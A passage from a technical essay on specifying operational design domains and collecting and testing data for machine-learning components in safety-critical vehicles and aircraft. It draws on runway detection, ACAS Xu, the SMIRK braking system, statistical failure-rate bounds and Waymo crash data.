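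Excluding conditions for which there are no data is sensible, and the developers of the take-off model did the same with airfields below sea level. But a reader of the finished ODD cannot tell whether it specifies "clear daylight" because clouds are dangerous, because the network performs poorly in other conditions, or because the software that generated the images could not render those conditions. If the reason isn't recorded, a later team may remove a limit that is still needed or keep one that no longer is.

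### The infinite set of images

These restrictions still describe the aircraft, the airport and the weather. When Cappi and colleagues first wrote the ODD in terms of what the detector receives, they defined it as an "infinite set of all images", covering every view that a landing on any of a very large number of runways could produce. They call this version basic and unexploitable, and treat it as an interim step. EASA's example uses a similar definition, the 512 by 512 colour images that a particular camera can capture while the aircraft flies over a given region under specified conditions.

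A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but engineers cannot use the definition to decide whether an image belongs to the set. They would need to know whether the image could have come from a landing, and judging that from the pixels alone involves recognising a runway, which is the task they are trying to specify.

Cappi and colleagues used geometry and expert knowledge to make the definition more useful.

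### What geometry can fix

Geometry works because the cone limits where the runway can appear in the image. The calculation has two steps. An "extrinsic" matrix converts the position of a runway corner on the ground into its position relative to the camera: X metres to the side, Y metres up or down and Z metres straight ahead. An "intrinsic" matrix then projects that position onto the image. In the simplest camera model, with coordinates measured from the centre of the image,

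x = f · X / Z and y = f · Y / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. An object of width W that faces the camera at distance Z therefore spans about f · W / Z pixels.

If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a runway is 45 metres wide, the runway's width at the aiming point spans 2,000 × 45 / 5,556, or about 16 pixels, from 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) away. At 0.08 nautical miles, when the aircraft is already over the runway, it spans about 600 pixels. The network therefore has to recognise the same object at sizes that differ by a factor of more than 37.

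The angles limit where the runway can appear in the image. A lateral path angle of 4° and a yaw of 10° can add up to 14°, so the aiming point lies within about 500 pixels of the centre horizontally. If the wings are level and the camera points along the aircraft's axis, the aiming point lies between about 130 pixels below the centre and 200 pixels above it. Engineers can derive such limits before they collect any images, and can reject a label that places the aiming point outside them.

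The limits apply only to the runway. At 3 nautical miles on a 3° approach, a runway 3,000 metres long and 45 metres wide covers fewer than 600 pixels. In a four-megapixel image, more than 99.9% of the pixels show something else, and the geometry does not determine their colour or brightness. A monitor also cannot check the limits from the image alone. It needs the runway's position, either from the detector's own output or from another source such as satellite navigation.

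Weather is harder to translate than geometry. Cappi and colleagues suggest converting it into image properties such as brightness and contrast, each with a range and a distribution. The distribution may depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. They ask engineers to justify every such translation, which is difficult because mist, dusk and a dirty lens can all reduce contrast. Contrast limits may therefore exclude images from permitted flights, and they may also admit images from flights in excluded weather.

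### Visual concepts and their ranks

Geometry cannot describe what makes a runway look like a runway. For this, Cappi and colleagues propose asking experts to list the visual features that people use and to rank them by their importance to the task:

- **Primary concepts** are essential. They include the runway's four-sided shape, a clear edge between it and its surroundings, and the main markings. If one is missing, the object is not a runway.
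- **Secondary concepts** support the decision without being essential, such as a control tower, parallel taxiways or tyre marks.
- **Tertiary concepts** should make no difference. Examples are the colour of the vegetation and nearby mountains, buildings or water.
- **Quaternary concepts** belong to objects that a network mistakes for runways. Cars and a central divider, for example, show that a long grey strip is a motorway.

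Engineers can estimate which parts of an image influenced a network's answer and compare those parts with the ranking. If the network relied on the colour of the grass, they have found a bias to remove by changing the training data or retraining. If it relied on tyre marks, they should check that it still works on a clean runway.

Cappi and colleagues recognise that the ranks change with distance. At 3 nautical miles, a threshold stripe 1.8 metres wide spans about 0.7 of a pixel, so the camera cannot resolve the individual stripes of the piano. By the strict definition, an image without a primary concept contains no runway, but the ODD includes this image. A straight stretch of motorway may look much like a runway from that distance. Engineers would need different lists for different distances, and a rule for the distances in between.

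Someone or something also has to recognise the concepts in each image. A program can compare a distance with 3 nautical miles, but it cannot decide by simple comparison whether an image shows "a clear edge between the runway and its surroundings". A person can judge this for images in a dataset, but during a landing the system would need another image-recognition component, whose input space would be just as hard to describe.

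### When the domain is a box

Some learned components avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers have built a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which neural networks replace a very large table of manoeuvre advice. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angles for its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

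Each of the five numbers that ACAS Xu takes as input has a minimum and a maximum. These limits form a five-dimensional box, and ten comparisons determine whether an input is inside it. Almost every point in the box describes an encounter that two aircraft could have. Pixel values have limits too, but almost every image within those limits is visual noise.

The box also makes proof possible. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified properties of these networks with a program that searches for violations. One property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The paper defined this situation by ranges for the five inputs, and the program showed that no point within those ranges leads to that advice in the networks checked. This result covers every encounter within the ranges, unlike a test, which examines one encounter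 at a time.

The proof relies on the fact that each internal unit in the networks outputs either zero or its input unchanged. Once the solver fixes which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the region violates the property. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations of zeroed and unchanged units, but the solver can discard large groups of them without examining each one. Inputs that share a combination form a class like those in the fan routine, because the network applies the same formula to all of them.

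Engineers can use similar methods on image networks, but the region they examine is usually small, such as a box around a single image. They might prove that changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels never makes a detector miss the runway in one particular photograph. To prove something about the whole landing ODD, they would need a mathematical description of all its images, which a faster solver would not supply.

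A proof over a box still depends on correct inputs and a complete list of them. If a faulty sensor reports an aircraft at 2 miles when it is at 1, every number may still be within range, which makes the input an inlier in Kaakai's terms. The networks consider one other aircraft at a time, so a second aircraft nearby could be a novelty. Writing down the ODD of such a component also takes work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) derives one for PYCASX, another collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The result is more detailed than other ODDs for the same task.

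### Which components keep the classical premise

The classical premise holds only if the inputs are the quantities that engineers use to state the operating conditions and the safety requirements. For example, "Do not advise 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is close and directly ahead" translates directly into limits on the inputs of ACAS Xu. Numeric inputs are not enough, because an image also consists of numbers, and a requirement such as "Draw a box that contains the whole runway" does not translate into limits on its pixels.

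Range checks are also less effective when much of the box they define lies outside the domain. In the take-off example, only a few combinations of speed and altitude are impossible, and engineers can exclude them with a simple formula. The inputs to an engine monitor that receives 40 temperatures and pressures are harder to bound. Each reading has a known range, but the readings depend on one another, so most combinations within those ranges may never occur. Range checks alone would accept many impossible states, but engineers can use the physics of the engine to set tighter bounds.

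A single system can contain both kinds of component. In the landing system, the final stage receives the runway's four corners as eight numbers. Its developers can limit those numbers, reject shapes the runway could not have when viewed from the approach cone, and test the calculation by conventional methods. The networks that produce the corners have no comparable limits on their inputs. Dividing the system this way keeps the part with unspecified inputs small, but wrong corners can still form a plausible runway and pass the checks.

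For those networks, engineers have a precise description of the aircraft's position, some limits on where the runway appears and a list of visual concepts, but together these don't determine which images belong to the ODD. To check their training data, Cappi and colleagues compared it with the test set, which they assumed faithfully represented the image-level ODD. Because this comparison only checks whether the training images resemble the test images, it can't reveal a kind of landing that is missing from both sets.

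## How to collect data that cover the domain

Engineers have to compare the data with the ODD itself to discover that a kind of landing is missing from both the training and the test images. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) recommends turning the ODD into an exhaustive list of attributes and describing every sample by its values for those attributes. Engineers can then check whether the data include every condition in the ODD, and whether each condition is as common in the data as they expect it to be in operation.

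### Completeness and representativeness

Cappi and colleagues quote definitions of completeness and representativeness from a draft of ED-324/ARP6983, the planned aviation standard. Completeness is the extent to which a dataset covers the ODD according to specified criteria. A dataset is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter follows a specified distribution.

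A dataset for the campus shuttle could have either property without the other. The table uses only two attributes, road surface and light, and its image counts (out of 1,000) are invented.

| | Dry, bright | Dry, dull | Wet, bright | Wet, dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in operation | 500 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Dataset A | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Dataset B | 550 | 150 | 0 | 300 |

Dataset A contains every combination, so it is complete by that criterion. It is not representative, because half of its images show a wet road and the developers expect 30%. Dataset B has exactly the expected shares of dry, wet, bright and dull images, so it is representative under the draft definition, which considers one parameter at a time. However, it has no images of a bright, wet road, where glare could hide a pedestrian.

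Comparing the shares of whole combinations would reveal the gap in dataset B. Even a random sample of images from real operation can miss rare conditions. If one image in 10,000 shows a pedestrian on crutches, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none. The developers need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of at least one.

Papers define terms such as "complete" differently. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) also requires a complete dataset to have suitable distributions and combinations of features, so a set of animal photographs is incomplete if the type of animal correlates inappropriately with the background. Mattioli and colleagues find no consensus on which properties make up data quality. A claim that a dataset is "complete" therefore means little unless its developers state their criteria.

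### Counting values, pairs and triples

Developers can choose among several criteria for how well the data cover the domain. The simplest requires every value of every attribute to appear at least once, after developers have divided continuous attributes such as rainfall into a few bands. A stricter one requires every combination of values of any t attributes to appear, where t is, for example, 2 or 3. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* includes a grid to help developers select methods for checking completeness and representativeness.

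Suppose an ODD has 20 attributes with four values each, and all combinations are possible. For each criterion, the table shows how many items the data must contain, how many cases are enough to contain them, and what happens when the developers add another attribute with four values.

| Criterion | Items to cover | Cases needed | Items with a 21st attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 80 | 4 | 84 |
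| Pairs | 3,040 | Between 16 and 125 | 3,360 |
| Triples | 72,960 | Between 64 and 712 | 85,120 |
| Full combinations | About 1.1 trillion | About 1.1 trillion | About 4.4 trillion |

With 20 attributes of four values each, there are 190 ways to choose two attributes and 16 combinations of values for each choice, which gives 3,040 pairs. The same calculation for triples gives 1,140 × 64 = 72,960. Covering them all takes far fewer cases, because each case contains 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The upper limits on the number of cases needed come from probability. A set of 125 cases chosen at random misses fewer than one pair on average, so at least one set of 125 covers every pair.

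Covering only single values is a very weak criterion, since four images can achieve it. If a tool reduces the set that covers all pairs to 40 cases, those cases contain at most 45,600 of the 72,960 triples, so more than a third are missing. Similarly, a set that covers all triples can miss failures that need four conditions at once. Developers who stop at pairs or triples are assuming that failures depend on only a few attributes at a time.

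In the table, an added attribute means only 320 more pairs or 12,160 more triples to cover. Someone also has to label all the existing images for it, and those images may all have the same value. If the new attribute is snow cover and no existing image shows any, a dataset that covered every pair and triple now covers 93% of pairs and 89% of triples, and the missing combinations have to come from new images.

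### Covering scenarios

Attributes of single images do not describe how a situation develops. For example, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may look, in each frame, like one who has been visible all along. Cappi and colleagues therefore require guarantees that the data cover operational scenarios as well as operating conditions. One scenario they give is an aircraft that approaches in a crosswind with its nose turned into the wind, then straightens to land.

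Developers measure scenario coverage by listing the scenarios they expect and calculating the share they have recordings of. Counting images would be misleading, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 600 images of a one-minute encounter. The list of scenarios, like the list of attributes, can be incomplete.

### Probabilistic models of the domain

A pair or a scenario counts as covered regardless of how often it occurs in operation. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that combinatorial test sets therefore cannot establish a learned component's accuracy. In one example, a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the network's accuracy there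 is 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting the cat and dog results in that ratio.

For a whole ODD, Wiesbrock obtains the weights from a "probabilistically extended ontology". This is a structured description of what can occur in the ODD, divided into classes such as "cold, snowing, regional railway line", with a probability for each class. Nobody can look up the probability of every class, so the modeller enters probabilities for each attribute separately and describes how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates a joint distribution that keeps the separate probabilities and follows the dependencies as closely as possible.

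Suppose it snows 10% of the time and is cold 40% of the time. If snow and temperature were independent, it would snow in warm weather 6% of the time. If a rule excludes snow in warm weather, the algorithm must assign all of the snow to cold weather. It is then cold without snow 30% of the time and warm without snow 60%, and both original figures still hold. For looser dependencies, such as warmer air around midday, the modeller specifies a curve and how widely the values scatter around it.

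Testers can draw cases at random from the finished model or use it to reweight old results. Reweighting cannot make up for a class with no examples, and it can give a few images a large influence on the result, so testers have to recalculate the result's statistical significance. Developers can also label a sample of their training data and compare its distribution with the model's.

Wiesbrock also proposes dividing the ODD until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. This is a statistical version of the equivalence class, in which samples from a class only have to fail equally often. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone could divide an ODD this way systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the division as fine as possible.

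The method is still largely untested. Wiesbrock reports that rough statistical models did better than combinatorial selection in earlier experiments on a simple example, but the method has yet to be compared with conventional ones on a concrete system. The joint distribution also depends on the modeller's judgement wherever nobody has measured how attributes occur together.

Even when the average error rate is measured correctly, the rate for one class can be dangerously high. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the detector misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. Developers therefore need enough data on each group that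 matters, including rare groups.

### SMIRK, a deliberately tiny domain

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues set out to cover an ODD small enough for a complete, public safety case. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its developers followed *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a University of York method in which data requirements address relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

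SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, its sensors are clean, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector then scores how different the object looks from the training data and rejects it if the score exceeds a threshold. If the object also passes some simple plausibility rules, the car brakes.

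The simulator offered eight suitable human figures. For each one, the developers scripted 616 scenarios:

- **Crossing the road:** 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 distances, from the left and from the right, which makes 560 scenarios.
- **Walking along the road:** 4 speeds × 7 sideways positions, towards the car and away from it, which makes 56 scenarios.

This gives 8 × 616 = 4,928 scenarios. The developers added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, in which the car must not brake.

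The developers also had to decide which distribution the data should match. Men make up 39% of Sweden's population but 57% of pedestrians killed in collisions with vehicles. The developers roughly followed the figures for deaths, then raised the share of women for fairness. The final mix was 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children.

Images of the same figure look much alike, so the developers never put one figure into two datasets. The development data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The internal test data contained another man and another woman. A separate team then verified the network on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The table gives the results of this verification, which used 208,884 images.

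| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of all images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images within 80 m with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

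Without the OOD detector, the network exceeded the limit on false detections. The OOD detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image to 1,024 numbers and reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. The detector rejected every geometric shape, which brought false detections below the limit. But it also rejected real pedestrians, and the number missed within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972.

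The developers switched the OOD detector off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at that range. They attribute this to the small number of close-up images in the training data.

For tests of the complete system, the developers divided six attributes into classes with 2,430 combinations and used a pairwise tool to select 25 scenarios. These scenarios cannot cover every pair of classes, although the developers report that they do. The six figures and five walking directions alone form 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of them. The published list includes 21 of the 30. It omits, for example, a child walking straight towards the car, which the image data include. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK never braked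 for a geometric shape.

All of this took place in simulation, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes contained only what a script put there. They therefore had very few objects that the network could mistake for a pedestrian, whereas a real road has bins, signposts and shadows. How to specify such negative examples for simulated data remains an open question.

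Later work on real driving data supports SMIRK's strict separation of figures. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test data often show the same places. When researchers separated the data by location, the measured performance of networks that draw road maps dropped significantly. Wiesbrock's reweighting, which also came after SMIRK, would let developers recalculate SMIRK's results for a different mix of pedestrians without rerunning the tests.

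### Filling gaps with synthetic data

SMIRK's developers could fill their grid because a script can produce any combination that the simulator supports. Developers of real systems can also simulate combinations for which they have few or no real images. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend simulation for scenarios that are difficult, expensive or unsafe to record. One dataset they cite, Adver-City, recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds intense glare and heavy fog.

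A synthetic image of fog is useful evidence only if the network responds to it much as it would to real fog. Cappi and colleagues left open whether the synthetic images in LARD, their dataset of runway images, meet this condition. They wrote that assessing a model trained only on synthetic data would require a methodology that did not yet exist. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that very similar scenarios could lead to considerably different results in different simulators.

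Developers can test a simulator by comparing a network's error rates on real and synthetic images of the same conditions. But they need the simulator most for conditions they have no real images of, and they cannot make the comparison there. If the error rates agree for light rain and the developers have no real images of heavy fog, they have to assume that the rates would agree for fog too.

Rendered images may also be cleaner than those from a real camera. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024), a paper on detecting emergency vehicles, calls for including lower-quality images in training data for safety-critical uses. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends acquiring data through a chain as close as possible to the one used in operation, and validating the system on data from the actual chain. Developers who follow this advice can use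 synthetic images for training and for finding failures, but need real ones for the final validation.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 require

Abbaspour and colleagues explain that under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, developers derive a dataset's requirements from the component's safety requirements and its ODD. They then design, build, verify, validate and maintain the dataset, and analyse throughout how its shortcomings could cause harm. They have to consider the dataset's accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

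Completeness is broader here than in the aviation draft. The data must cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data, and the metadata must be complete. A dataset is incomplete if it has no night images and the vehicle is meant to drive at night, or if it has very few obstacles at close range. Independence means that no information leaks from one dataset to another. Developers violate it if they put consecutive frames of a video into the training and test sets, or record both sets on the same streets in the same weather.

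ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a working detector that fails to recognise a pedestrian. In the process Borg and colleagues summarise, developers identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and test the system in known hazardous scenarios. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and add any they find to the known set. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. The test data therefore have to include both the known hazardous scenarios and data collected while searching for new ones.

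Developers have to decide for themselves how much data is enough. Borg and colleagues note that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements and leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Abbaspour and colleagues also describe existing standards as high-level guidance, and try to turn that guidance into measurable requirements. Two developers with the same ODD could therefore choose different criteria, such as pairs and triples, and both argue that their data are complete.

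### Attributes that nobody has named

The network's errors can sometimes reveal a missing attribute, such as wet leaves, which a coverage figure cannot do. If the named attributes accounted for everything that affects the network, its errors would be spread roughly evenly across recordings with the same attribute values.

Suppose the shuttle's developers have 1,000 images of pedestrians on wet asphalt in daylight, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 20. Fifteen of these misses come from the 50 images taken on one stretch of road. The failure rate is 2% overall, but 30% on that stretch and about 0.5% elsewhere. The developers look at the images from that stretch and notice wet leaves. Developers who try many groupings will find some clusters by chance, so they should confirm the effect with new images before they add an attribute for leaves.

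The SMIRK results contain a cluster of this kind. Borg and colleagues report that the OOD detector caused 2,762 additional misses, of which 2,546 were of men, 203 of children and 13 of women. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where each figure appears in about 31,000 images. SMIRK therefore missed the worker in about 8% of the close images, above the 7% limit that it meets on average.

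Clothing is a more plausible explanation than the figure's sex, since none of the figures in the development data wears work clothes. Sex is unlikely to be the reason, because the OOD detector wrongly rejected the man in the internal test data in only ten images. Borg and colleagues reported results by distance, speed, visibility, sex and age group, but not by clothing.

Such a cluster can form only if the condition occurs somewhere in the data. If the shuttle's developers record all their images in spring, the images show no wet leaves on the road, so the data contain no detector errors caused by them. The first of these errors then occur in October, when the shuttle is already in service.

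## What testing inside the domain establishes

Suppose the shuttle's developers have added wet leaves to the ODD and collected images for every combination of its attributes. They test the detector on one image from the cell (combination of attribute values) "wet asphalt, dull light, adult crossing", and it finds the pedestrian. One correct result would let them move on to the next class if they were testing the fan routine, but it gives them much less reason to expect that the detector will find the next adult who crosses a wet road in dull light.

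### Two images in the same cell

The fan routine treats 70 and 75 alike because its programmer wrote one instruction for all readings from 60 to 89, but nobody writes such an instruction for a cell of images. Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error on the training images, which does not make it treat two images alike just because people describe them in the same words. The network's huge set of parameters determines where one answer changes to another, and these boundaries need not follow the edges of the cells. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that they can be very complex.

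A detector typically gives each possible object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.52 in one frame and 0.48 in the next briefly disappears from the output. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in video, calls this "detector flicker" and compensates by keeping an object for up to two missed frames if its last detection had a high confidence score. Neighbouring frames nearly always show the same road, light and pedestrian, so developers could not have separated the detection from the miss by dividing the ODD more finely.

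Detectors also miss people in ordinary photographs. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested a detector on COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and it found only 64.3% of the people. They added a second model that predicts when the detector will fail and rejects those images. In the images this model accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people and missed the rest without any warning. Many people in COCO are small or partly hidden, and a detector should do better on a pedestrian a few metres ahead of a shuttle. But these results show that misses can happen without a sensor fault or unusual weather. Small changes deliberately made to an image can also cause a network to produce a wrong output.

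Cheng and Yan's "believed equivalence" gives no basis for predicting the next result either. A test set with one image per class meets their formal definition automatically, because no class contains a second image that could give a different result. If a later image gives a different result, engineers can always restore the equivalence by adding a category that contains only that image.

Much smaller cells would make the inference more plausible. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) divides the input space into cells so small that all inputs in one cell should have the same correct answer. It estimates how often the network is wrong in each cell and weights the results by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. For cells without data, the method treats the network's most common prediction as the correct answer, assuming that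 the network does better than random guessing. If the network is wrong about most of such a cell, the method will count its errors as correct. For images, nearly every cell would be empty, since splitting the range of each number in a 224 by 224 colour image into just two halves gives 2^150,528 cells.

### Zero failures in n tests

Engineers can replace the equivalence class with a statistical claim. They need an operational profile, which is the expected frequency of each condition in use. They then draw test cases at random from it and count the failures.

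If the detector fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Suppose it passes them all. Engineers can then rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, engineers need 2,995 tests without a failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives this figure for errors in reading documents. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 100 million, the limit Wiesbrock uses in an example about missed people, takes about 300 million tests without a failure. If each test is one encounter with a pedestrian and the shuttle has 100 encounters a day, the first target takes 30 days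 and the second about 8,200 years.

Any failure increases the number of tests:

| Failures observed | Tests needed for 1 in 1,000 | Tests needed for 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | About 300 million |
| 1 | About 4,700 | About 470 million |
| 2 | About 6,300 | About 630 million |

Engineers have to choose a row before they start testing. If they extend the test after each failure until the result looks acceptable, they get more than one chance to pass, and the 95% no longer holds. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops, but it requires somewhat more tests.

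A test plan that allows no failures also rejects many good detectors. A detector that fails once in 2,000 cases fails half as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a test that limits both the chance of accepting a bad detector and the chance of rejecting a good one. If engineers set each chance at 5%, the formula gives about 31,500 tests for this detector.

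Conventional programs can need far fewer tests, because engineers can prove that they work correctly in some cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a limit of one failure in a billion runs. Showing by sampling alone that a program meets this limit takes about three billion runs. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the cases expected in use, engineers need only about three million runs to test the rest. They can produce proofs of this kind for the collision-avoidance networks with five numerical inputs, but not for the pedestrian detector.

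Engineers also need a correct label for every test image. For 300 million images they would have to automate the labelling, and the labels would have to be more reliable than the detector. If the labelling software and the detector both miss a person in dark clothing at dusk, the test counts the detector's output as correct.

### From the average back to the cell

The detector could meet an overall limit of 1 failure per 1,000 encounters and still fail on 10% of encounters on wet roads in dull light, if those conditions make up 1% of all encounters. To show that it also meets the limit on wet roads in dull light, the developers need 2,995 failure-free tests under those same conditions.

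*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting objects with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), counts tests this way, separately for each condition. It notes that a few recordings with many errors can show that a detector exceeds its permitted error rate in fog, but showing that it stays within that rate takes a number of recordings equal to about three divided by the rate, even if the detector makes no errors.

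In SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, six attributes gave 2,430 combinations. If each combination could be treated as an equivalence class, one test for each would be enough. To bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 in every combination, with 95% confidence in each bound, a tester would need about 7.3 million tests. Some of the 2,430 bounds could still easily be wrong. For 95% confidence that all of them hold together, one standard method divides the 5% chance of error among the combinations, which increases the total to about 26 million tests.

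The 3/n bound doesn't apply to the 25 scenarios in which SMIRK's developers tested the complete system, because a tool chose them for coverage instead of drawing them from an operational profile.

### Video frames are not independent tests

Suppose a camera records five one-minute encounters with pedestrians at ten frames a second, producing 3,000 frames. The 600 frames of each encounter show the same person in the same coat against the same background, so a detector that recognises the person in one frame will probably do so in most of the others. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all 3,000 frames, the formula appears to give a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but the frames are not 3,000 independent tests.

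Statisticians often estimate the effective number of independent tests as

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same encounter. If ρ is 0, all 3,000 frames count. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 49 tests, and the bound is about 6%. If ρ is 1, only the five encounters count, and the failure rate could be as high as 45%. Engineers can't estimate ρ from a recording without failures, so the cautious choice is to count each encounter once.

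The same problem arises with any feature that many images share. SMIRK's verification data contained 208,884 images but only three different human figures. The sample size for a claim about how the system responds to people of different appearance is therefore closer to three than to the number of images.

Errors in video often span consecutive frames, so *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) treats each run of failing frames as one failure episode when it evaluates SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in video. Counting episodes or encounters also gives a more useful failure rate than counting frames, because one missed frame rarely causes a collision but several seconds of misses can.

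Correlation also matters in operation. In Pai's aviation example, a component confirms a runway sign only if enough of the model's last n responses are hits. Suppose the shuttle uses a similar rule and brakes when at least two of five frames show a pedestrian, and the detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the shuttle fails to brake in about 1 in 2,200 encounters. If the detector misses each pedestrian in either all five frames or none, the shuttle fails to brake in 1 in 10 encounters.

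### When the operational profile changes

The 3/n bound holds for the profile the engineers drew their tests from. Suppose the shuttle passes 2,995 independent tests, 2% of them in light between 1,000 and 2,000 lux. The university then extends the timetable into the early evening, and 20% of the shuttle's inputs now fall in that range. The shuttle is still inside its ODD, which requires at least 1,000 lux. But the tests no longer show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because nearly all the failures could occur in dim light, which is now ten times as common. If the mix of images within each band of light stays the same, the tests support only a limit of 1 in 100.

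The same reasoning applies to any change of profile. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. If the new profile includes a kind of input that was absent from the old one, no such k exists. For example, a nursery that opens beside the campus loop may bring small children onto the road. Children are pedestrians, so they are inside the ODD, but if the old profile contained none, the tests give no bound on the failure rate under the new one.

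Hodge and colleagues call such a change a "covariate shift", meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. An ODD in the style of ISO 34503 lists permitted conditions without their frequencies, so it doesn't reveal the shift. EASA's component-level ODD includes the distribution of each parameter, so developers who follow it could at least notice that the light no longer matches the specified distribution.

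### Many rare conditions

One pedestrian on crutches in 10,000 images has little effect on a failure rate, and the same is true of one person carrying a mirror or one wearing a carnival costume. The combined effect of such rare cases can be much larger.

Suppose the shuttle could meet 10,000 kinds of unusual pedestrian, each kind appears in one encounter in 10 million, and the detector fails on all of them. Together they appear in one encounter in 1,000. If the detector also fails in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, the unusual pedestrians cause 99% of the failures, although each kind adds only 1 in 10 million to the failure rate.

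Fixing these failures one at a time is slow. In a million encounters, the shuttle will meet about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. If the developers correct the detector for all of them, the failure rate from unusual pedestrians falls only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. To reduce it to 1 in 100 million, they would need about 115 million encounters, then another 300 million to demonstrate the result. Each correction also produces a new network, and the developers would need a reason to believe the old test results still apply.

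Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict what share of encounters will be of kinds not yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. In this example, about 905 kinds appear once in the first million encounters, which correctly gives 0.09%. The method works only if someone can tell when two encounters are of the same kind, which again depends on having named the right attributes.

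### Evidence from Waymo's fleet

A large enough fleet can answer part of this objection, because it encounters rare conditions as often as they occur, and nobody has to list them first. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week and so regularly face many challenging situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It adds that its crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers if its cars could not handle these situations.

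*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

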